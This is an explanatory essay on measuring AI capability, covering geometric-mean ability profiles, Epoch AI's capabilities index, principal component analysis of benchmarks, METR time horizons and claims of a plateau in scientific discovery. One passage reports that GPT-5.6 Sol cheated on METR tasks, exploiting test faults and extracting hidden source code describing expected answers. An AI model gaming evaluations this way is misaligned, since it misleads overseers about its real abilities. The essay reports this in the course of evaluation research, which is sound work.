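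These low scores depend heavily on the number used to replace a score of zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on storing memories, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a floor of one billionth it would be about 8%, and with a floor of 1% it would be about 39%. The combined score of 24% would rise to about 36% with the 1% floor. No test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of one billionth, so there is no good way to choose between these results.

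Fourati supports the combined score by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is very weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can be similar by coincidence, and these would not have been close if the puzzles had been harder or easier.

How finely a researcher divides the abilities also matters, because a model is more likely to score zero somewhere when a test has more categories. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 70% for reasoning by adding up its marks on five smaller skills. GPT-5 got zero on one of them, adapting to unstated rules, which contributes a tenth of the reasoning score. Fourati's weighted geometric mean for reasoning is therefore 19%.

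Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmarks, and the published scores show that one test can change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58% against 57%, but a lower geometric mean, 40% against 42%. The reversal comes entirely from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. A scientist who never needs a model to operate a computer through its screen would have no reason to choose between the two based on that test.

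The choice between the two kinds of average depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people already use long prompts to compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory, and web searches to compensate for unreliable recall. They consider these workarounds brittle. That may be right for work that lasts weeks, but a search is often a good substitute for remembering a melting point. The right average and weights therefore depend on the project.

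### What a profile for science should report

A profile for scientists should list tasks within each field, because GPT-5's scores on SDE differed far more between two chemistry tasks than between chemistry and biology. The profile can end with J or an average, as long as the researcher explains how they chose and weighted the tasks.

Each score should come with the results of a named reference group, such as graduate students or working specialists, and the number of people in it, because small groups add a lot of error. With 20 specialists, the estimated average is typically off by about 0.22 standard deviations, and the estimated standard deviation by about 16%. A model whose true z-score is 2 could easily be measured as 1.6 or 2.4, even before counting error in its own score.

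Comparisons between models and people depend on the tools each has. Morris and colleagues' index compares a model without tools to people without aids, which helps show what the model itself can do. Burnell and colleagues would rather test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since that is what people use. They admit that this is a bit like deciding that someone has become more intelligent because they have a calculator. A scientist choosing a system needs results for the whole system, with the harness described and the same software available to the human group. The description should also include the answer format. In ReLE, specialised agent models trained on the exact format of the test scored 74.8 at using tools, while commercial models scored 62.4.

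Error bars should account for more than the choice of test questions. Burnell and colleagues add that a system's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially a long one, and that a test may not measure the ability it is named after. Repeated runs can measure that variation. Checking whether a test measures the intended ability requires another test of the same skill, ideally with different questions and format.

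The comparison between Kimi K2.6, equipped with NMR tools, and graduate students is close to a usable entry. It shows that the model is roughly at the level of graduate students on small molecules, which is more useful to a chemist than a jaggedness index. But with only 15 molecules, the model's score has a standard error of about 12 points, which is too large to show whether the model or the students are better.

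## Whether one general score can stand for many abilities

Comparing 30 models by their ability profiles is slow, and most models haven't been tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, instead gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calculates the index from 41 benchmarks, although most models have been tested on only some of them.

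The index predicts fairly well how models will rank on most benchmarks. It can't show whether any model is equally good at everything, because a weakness that all models share lowers scores in the same way as a hard test.

### How the index is fitted

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the logistic curve from exam design with one extra number, a slope:

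score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability score, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope describes how quickly scores rise with ability, which depends on how much the benchmark's questions differ in difficulty. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88% if the slope is 2 and 62% if it is 0.5.

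Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

Scores from models that have taken several tests show how hard those tests are relative to one another. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath. The formula gives each model a single ability score, so the gap must mean that FrontierMath is harder. Once enough models have taken both, the index can compare an old model that took only the mock AIME with a new one that took only FrontierMath.

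As with the simpler curve, the predictions don't change if every ability and difficulty shifts by the same amount, or if they all double and the slopes halve. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A ten-point gap should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale, though a score has no meaning on its own.

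A single ability value for each model is enough to reproduce most of the scores. The formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures probably overstate the index's accuracy somewhat, because the program estimated the abilities from the same scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

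The result also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without testing anything new. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model built only for chemistry could get a low ECI and still be excellent at chemistry.

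### Weaknesses that all models share

Suppose chemists find two tests equally easy, one on planning reactions and one on interpreting NMR spectra, but every language model is two units worse at the second. When Epoch AI fits the index, the NMR test gets a difficulty two units higher. With slopes of 1, a model of ability 1 would score 73% and 27% on the two tests, and a model of ability 2 would score 88% and 50%. The formula reproduces all four scores exactly with one ability per model, so the index does not show that both models are very uneven by the chemists' standard.

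The fit cannot avoid this because it includes only models. Epoch AI explains in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) that the index reflects how difficult tasks are for AI systems on average, not for people. A model can therefore have a high ECI despite a serious gap in ability, as long as competing models have the same gap.

Leading models' scores on SDE's chemistry scenarios were highly correlated, so an index fitted to those scenarios would treat much of the large gap between retrosynthesis and NMR as a difference in difficulty. The index would be most accurate when models share the same strengths and weaknesses, but it can't detect that shared unevenness.

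### What a principal component is

ECI assumes that one number is enough to summarize a model's abilities. *Principal component analysis* can help check this assumption. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, usually rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

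If the models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, the first component will account for most of the variance, and the others will be small. When every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. It would be 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and there were very many models. The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. A correlation of 0.5 gives 63% with four benchmarks but 54% with 12, so shares from different studies aren't directly comparable.

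This calculation does not measure whether a model is equally able across the sciences. The first component would account for all the variance both in the parallel case, where two imaginary models each scored 40 points higher in chemistry than in physics, and in the crossing case, where each model led in a different science. In the crossing case, though, chemistry and physics would have weights of opposite sign. A dominant component is evidence of general ability only if its weights are all positive. Even then, it shows that models rank in a similar order on different tests, not that any model is equally good at what those tests measure.

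Different benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 would rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover many years of models tend to agree more than those that cover a few months.

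### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the data behind ECI. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar, and the largest is 0.30, for GPQA-Diamond.

To see which other components might be real, Epoch AI compared them with components computed from a table of random numbers of the same size. Only the second reached borderline significance. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, and negative weights to tests of visual understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

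The "about half" figure is somewhat uncertain because many models had no scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI kept only models with at least eight scores, then filled each gap with an average of the scores of the five most similar models. This could make models look more alike than they are, or add noise, depending on how similar those five models really were.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and companies work on all of them at once because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

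The difference matters a lot for neglected areas of science. In the deep world, a model with a higher general score should also be better at a rare materials science technique that no company has trained for, but in the contingent world it might be no better. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch suggests testing the theory with a benchmark of something unusual, but outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

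### A larger first component in 2026

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a later study, found that the first component accounted for a considerably higher share of the variance, 79.4%. The second component was smaller than one would expect from random numbers. The study used scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026, which had 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the study.

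Several differences probably explain why this is so much more than Epoch AI's half. One tester ran all 12 benchmarks with one harness, which removes differences in test setup. Zhu also used only configurations with complete results, so he had no missing scores to fill in. And he left out the leaderboard's only test with images because too few models had taken it. In Epoch AI's analysis, tests of visual understanding were among those that separated Claude from other models.

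Part of the component reflects progress over time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' positions on the main factor, which is closely related to the first component. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

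A scientist choosing a model this month is comparing models of about the same age, so the share after removing release date is more relevant than the headline figure, though it is less certain.

Zhu then tested the single score by using models' scores on 11 benchmarks to predict their scores on a twelfth. The four benchmarks predicted this way covered paid professional work or multi-step tasks. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance, and three separate factors raised this to 81%. The gain was statistically clear with the simple linear methods that predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. On average, the extra factors also improved predictions for the eight academic benchmarks.

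The average contains most of the useful information. Its typical error was nearly half the standard deviation of the models' scores. That is small enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but two leading models may well differ by less than this error.

### The fall from 92% to 64%

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that general ability in models rose and then split into separate abilities. He collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and grouped them by period. The table shows the results for the benchmarks MMLU (broad knowledge), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and HumanEval (programming).

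| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second ability emerged then, the ability to carry out long chains of reasoning, which is distinct from broad recall. This is plausible because reasoning helps much more with some tasks than with others.

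But the 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer says he can't confirm the result statistically. After rescaling, the scores of four models can vary in at most three independent ways, so one of them will always look important. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% therefore can't show whether general ability weakened, disappeared or stayed as strong as before.

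Saturation could also have lowered the share. By late 2024 the best models scored close to full marks on some of these tests. When the real differences between models are small, grading errors and luck make up more of the variance, so correlations between tests fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as ever.

When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, without dropping the earlier ones, the first component's share stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Removing the trend over time, much as Zhu did, lowered the share from 93% to 81%. A general component therefore still dominates in his own data, and the evidence for its decline is weak.

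Krakauer also looks for specialisation in the residuals, the parts of the scores left after subtracting the first component. With GPQA-Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the ten correlations between residuals averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He interprets this as evidence that general ability had been hiding specialised ones. But most of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. The first component gives the five benchmarks almost equal weight, so each model's residuals must add up to roughly zero, and a positive residual on one test requires negative ones elsewhere. Five sets of residuals that add up to zero and have equal spread would have an average correlation of −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities.

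The exceptions were MATH and GPQA-Diamond, which remained positively correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, at 0.53. This may reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine calculation or coding, but the correlations come from only 19 models.

### How many abilities there are

Other researchers have found different numbers of abilities. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found two factors across 591 models and 12 tests: a general one, and one for knowledge, reading and writing. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, applied a similar method to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and, according to Zhu, found eight factors.

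These results don't necessarily conflict. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models that exist and to narrow sets of benchmarks. It notes, for example, that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests. An analysis can't find a separate laboratory ability in a collection that has no laboratory tasks. The results also depend on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to count. Zhu's comparison with random numbers was stricter than the rules Maimon and colleagues used.

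The blog also objects to the idea that general-purpose models have only one to three underlying abilities. That would be an odd conclusion, but a component analysis doesn't imply it. The analysis counts the ways in which the tested models differ from one another, which can be far fewer than their abilities. If models had a thousand separate skills and companies improved all of them at the same pace, the analysis would find one component.

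### Separate scores for mathematics, software and security

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for particular fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, which now comes from a Bayesian model, and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in one field only. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the field. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

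Using this method, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude models did better at software engineering than their general scores predicted, and worse at mathematics. The software advantage appeared in most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within a point of their general scores. This supports the earlier finding of Claudiness, but not independently, because both analyses draw on the same collection of benchmarks.

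The same pattern appeared among the leading models of September 2026. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest general score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics with 170. In software engineering, however, it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who chose a model for programming by its general score would have picked Astra, despite its lower software engineering score.

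A three-point gap isn't large. It amounts to less than three months of progress at the general index's recent pace, and some of it may be due to error. In Epoch AI's table of general scores, o3 scores 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. A field score based on fewer benchmarks will often be less precise.

The choice of scale also limits these comparisons. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in the field versions as well as the general one, so those two models look perfectly even whatever their actual strengths, and every other model's unevenness is measured relative to theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most "Claude-y" models in the component analysis. Because every field has the same two fixed points, the scores also can't show whether models have improved faster in mathematics or in software over the long run.

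Epoch AI describes versions of the general index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for chemistry, biology, physics or the natural sciences as a whole. Users can build their own from the benchmarks in the general index, but a science version would rely heavily on question sets such as GPQA-Diamond. A model's score on that benchmark is a poor guide to whether it can interpret a spectrum or finish a project.

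The cybersecurity version of the index shows how a better chemistry version could work. The general index had almost no security tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and fitted all the benchmarks again. A chemistry version would similarly need many tests of actual chemical tasks, taken by many models that already have scores on other benchmarks. SDE has suitable scenarios, but Song and colleagues tested only ten models on its questions. Even with enough data, a chemistry version would only compare models with each other, so it would again treat a weakness they all had in NMR as a sign that the tests were difficult.

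### Four abilities and a human baseline

Including people in the data reveals some weaknesses that models share. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

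An extension of ECI from late summer 2026 deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities, *a₁* to *a₄*. Each benchmark has a weight *w* for each ability, a difficulty *d* and a score *g* that one could get by guessing:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d)))

The test-takers include nine human groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. The formula adds the weighted abilities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This is convenient for predicting benchmark scores but less realistic for research in which one failed stage ruins the project. The researchers also tried a version in which doing well on a test requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

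Four abilities predicted scores left out of the fit much better than one did, but the data cover only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, an average of about six scores per test-taker. Many sets of abilities fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs at first produced different sets. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new model in a series is likely to be better than the one before. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four still placed the human groups differently.

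The researchers named the abilities after the tests that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks), and older question-answering tests. The leading models were probably ahead of average people but behind experts in fluid intelligence, and ahead of every human group in science. People were also ahead on the older tests, but that lead means little because nobody had run most of those tests on current models.

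The researchers warn against taking the science result as evidence that models are better scientists. The tests that define this ability are mostly multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics, along with FrontierMath. On one chemistry test, specialists with doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The specialists scored low because the questions covered so much of chemistry, and the researchers conclude that such tests mainly reward remembering facts from across a whole field. The tests don't require a model to choose an experiment or notice that one has failed.

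## Reading change over months when fields move at different speeds

Scores from a single date show how good a model is in each field, but not how fast models are improving there. Models could be poor at interpreting spectra but improving quickly, while their scores on chemistry quizzes hardly rise because they already get most answers right. A scientist deciding whether to wait six months for a better model needs to know both the current scores and how fast they are rising.

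To compare how fast models improve in different fields, researchers need a unit that applies to all of them. METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, uses the time a task takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

### How a time horizon works

METR uses the logistic curve from exam design, with ability and difficulty both measured in doublings of time:

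chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average in METR's software tests. A 400-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the logarithm is −2 and the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or 23%. Its chance rises to 77% on a 25-minute task and 80% on a 20-minute task, but reaches 99% only on a task that takes a person about 30 seconds.

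The horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original tests. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its ability was very uneven even among tasks of similar length in one field.

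### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied this method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models' horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

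The only science benchmark with a usable trend was GPQA-Diamond, which mixes biology, chemistry and physics. The comparison therefore can't show whether models improve faster at chemistry than at biology, and it covers no laboratory work.

The individual figures are also rough. Some benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, and for those METR assumed a slope of 0.6. If a model scores 80% on tasks that all take an hour, its horizon is five hours with that slope but 2.2 hours with a slope of 1.2. Some of the human times came from one researcher, who timed himself on mathematics problems and estimated the programming times from his own practice for job interviews.

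### Constant lags and growing gaps

A 50-fold gap between two horizons is about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50). If both horizons double every four months, the weaker field stays about 23 months behind the stronger one. The ratio also stays at 50, but the difference in minutes grows. Horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes become 800 and 16 after a year. Someone who looks only at the minutes could conclude that the weaker field is falling further behind, although both are improving at the same rate.

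When the horizon doubles at different rates in two fields, the slower field falls further behind over time. Suppose models start with a horizon of 100 minutes in both fields, and it doubles every four months in one and every 20 months in the other. After 20 months, the horizons are 3,200 and 200 minutes. The faster field reached 200 minutes after four months, so the slower one is 16 months behind.

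A weak field can catch up only by improving faster than the strong one. Even if the weak field's horizon doubled every three months and the strong field's every four, a 50-fold gap would take more than five years to close. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

The difference between level and speed also matters for criticisms of how METR timed people on its tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does it for their job. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers at tasks from METR's codebase.

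If every human time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be correct. At a doubling every four months, models would reach any given horizon about 13 months later than the chart implies. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the doubling time. Such an error is hard to rule out because, in the test suite that METR introduced in January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

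### When length is a poor guide to difficulty

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In video understanding, this relationship is weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but that figure is a poor measure of how hard the questions are, since a person can skip through a long video to find the relevant part.

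METR found a similar problem with GPQA-Diamond. The best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so METR could not reliably estimate the models' time horizons. On a set of freelance programming jobs, one model's success was not significantly related to how much each job paid, so price doesn't work as a substitute for time either.

Many scientific tasks are probably hard to place on this scale. A reaction may need to run overnight while the chemist does something else, and it isn't obvious whether those hours should count. Some of SDE's questions about metal complexes are practically impossible for experts without software, so there is no human time to measure. For such tasks, the share solved is more informative than a horizon.

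### METR's measurements in 2026

Even in software, METR's original tasks have become too easy to measure the best models precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The model's apparent lead over its predecessors could therefore be partly chance. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

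The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

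METR has since relied more on other kinds of test. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

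Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and people were better than models at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance can be low and still improve quickly, as it did in computer use in 2025. To measure the rate of improvement, METR would need results on the same tasks from models released at different times.

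### Points, log-odds and errors

The choice of scale can change which field seems to be improving fastest. Going from 50% to 60% is a gain of ten points, while going from 90% to 95% is a gain of only five. But on the logistic curve, ability depends on the *log-odds* of success:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of questions solved and ln is the natural logarithm. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 units, and a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, so the smaller gain in percentage points is nearly twice as large in log-odds.

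*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) lists the best scores on three benchmarks at about the start of 2025 and in October. The table shows the gains on three scales.

| Benchmark | Best scores | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% → 25% | 20 | 1.85 | 21% |
| FrontierMath | 10% → 25% | 15 | 1.10 | 17% |
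| GPQA-Diamond | 75% → 85% | 10 | 0.64 | 40% |

GPQA-Diamond had the smallest gain in points and log-odds, but the largest share of errors eliminated. A laboratory that has to correct every wrong answer by hand might care most about that share. Log-odds are a better measure of how much the models improved, but they aren't fully comparable between benchmarks. If all the questions in a test are about equally hard, a small increase in ability produces a large jump in log-odds.

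OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports agents' estimated success rates on real AI research tasks at the company. On tasks that take people two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, but in log-odds the longer tasks improved somewhat more, by 1.28 against 1.05.

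These figures also allow a rough estimate of the time horizon. If we assume that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve through the two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These values could be quite wrong because the curves extend far beyond the tasks OpenAI reported, but they show that a model can improve quickly at one level of reliability and slowly at another.

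This may partly explain why observers disagree about the trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that horizons on real research tasks are much shorter than benchmark results imply, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had predicted. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The claim that horizons are shorter on real work seems well supported, but the evidence for slower growth covers only a few months at one company.

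### Why ability has no natural unit

A degree Celsius is the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale. Benchmark scores have no such unit, and Lewis argues that no other measure of AI ability has one either.

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which are a real unit, but they still don't settle how large an advance is. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Measured in doublings, it is a much more ordinary step of 1.3 doublings.

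He also found that each gain of about six percentage points on METR's tests corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon. The time people need for a task may itself increase exponentially with the task's difficulty. If so, the horizon's exponential growth comes partly from measuring difficulty in human time.

Equal steps on Epoch AI's general index, ECI, are meant to represent equal advances, but Lewis replies that this depends on assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same shape of curve. That is a good objection to precise claims, such as one release being twice as big an advance as another. It matters less for the broad trend, and he accepts that a different curve would leave most of the picture unchanged.

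A delay in months is often the safest way to describe a gap, because it doesn't depend on the scale. If one company's model reaches a score in March and a competitor's reaches the same score on the same test in September, the competitor is six months behind whether the scale is points, log-odds or doublings.

Whether progress is speeding up depends on the scale. ECI and METR's time horizons both began to rise faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Lewis suggests that new tests may have caused part of this acceleration. He estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which means they separate models more sharply. METR's longer tasks may also separate models more sharply than its short ones.

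He considers the evidence far from conclusive. One way to test his theory is to look at companies that reached the same level later. If the tests caused the change, each company's progress should appear to speed up at about the same score. If reasoning models caused it, the change should come when each company adopted them, whatever its score at the time.

### Growth in Epoch AI's index

The highest ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 16 points would be 3.2 doublings in 13 months, or about one every four months. This matches the pace METR measured earlier, but it is weak evidence that the pace continued, because the conversion comes from older models.

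By contrast, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's investigation found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on easily measured tasks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) METR's data included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change in pace.

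Both results can be right, since one tracks the best public model from any company and the other tracks a single company's internal progress. But mixing internal and public models requires care with dates. Suppose a company gains 15 points in the year between two public releases. If an analyst dates the older model by its release but the newer one by its completion three months before release, the same gain appears to take only nine months, and the pace seems a third faster. The analyst should date all models the same way, either by completion or by release.

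### SDE's evidence for a plateau

Song and colleagues argue that making models larger and letting them reason longer brings diminishing returns in scientific discovery. One of their three supporting comparisons is between GPT-5's medium and high reasoning settings. It measures the effect of extra computing on one model, so it can't show whether later models were improving.

They also report only a marginal gain from o3 to GPT-5. OpenAI released these models about four months apart, and GPT-5 scores only about three points higher on ECI, so we would expect a small difference on SDE even without a plateau.

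The eight scenarios in which GPT-5 did worse don't show much either, because the cut-off of 0.075 is less than two questions in a 20-question scenario. If two equally good models disagree on six of the 20 questions, the newer one will be at least two questions behind about a third of the time. With 43 scenarios of that size, luck alone would produce about 15 such results. Larger scenarios would lower that number, but eight would still be unsurprising.

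The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Song and colleagues had to guess where o3 fits among the GPT-5 models. Within the GPT-5 family, performance rose in all four sciences from the smallest model to the largest.

The best evidence for a plateau is the negligible gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5-chat, models more than a year apart. The comparison excludes extended reasoning by design, though reasoning was a major source of progress in that period. It suggests that models without reasoning improved little on these questions, but it doesn't show that frontier models plateaued. Song and colleagues say that progress hasn't stalled.

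FrontierMath's hardest tier shows how quickly a low score can go out of date. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The later score is from a corrected set with 43 problems instead of 50, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

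Mathematics has advantages that much of science lacks, such as answers that a computer can check, so SDE's scores need not have risen as much. Newer models have done better at working out simple structures from NMR data, but those tests used different molecules and tools. The most direct test of the plateau would be to run the newer models on SDE's original questions in the same harness.

### False signals of progress

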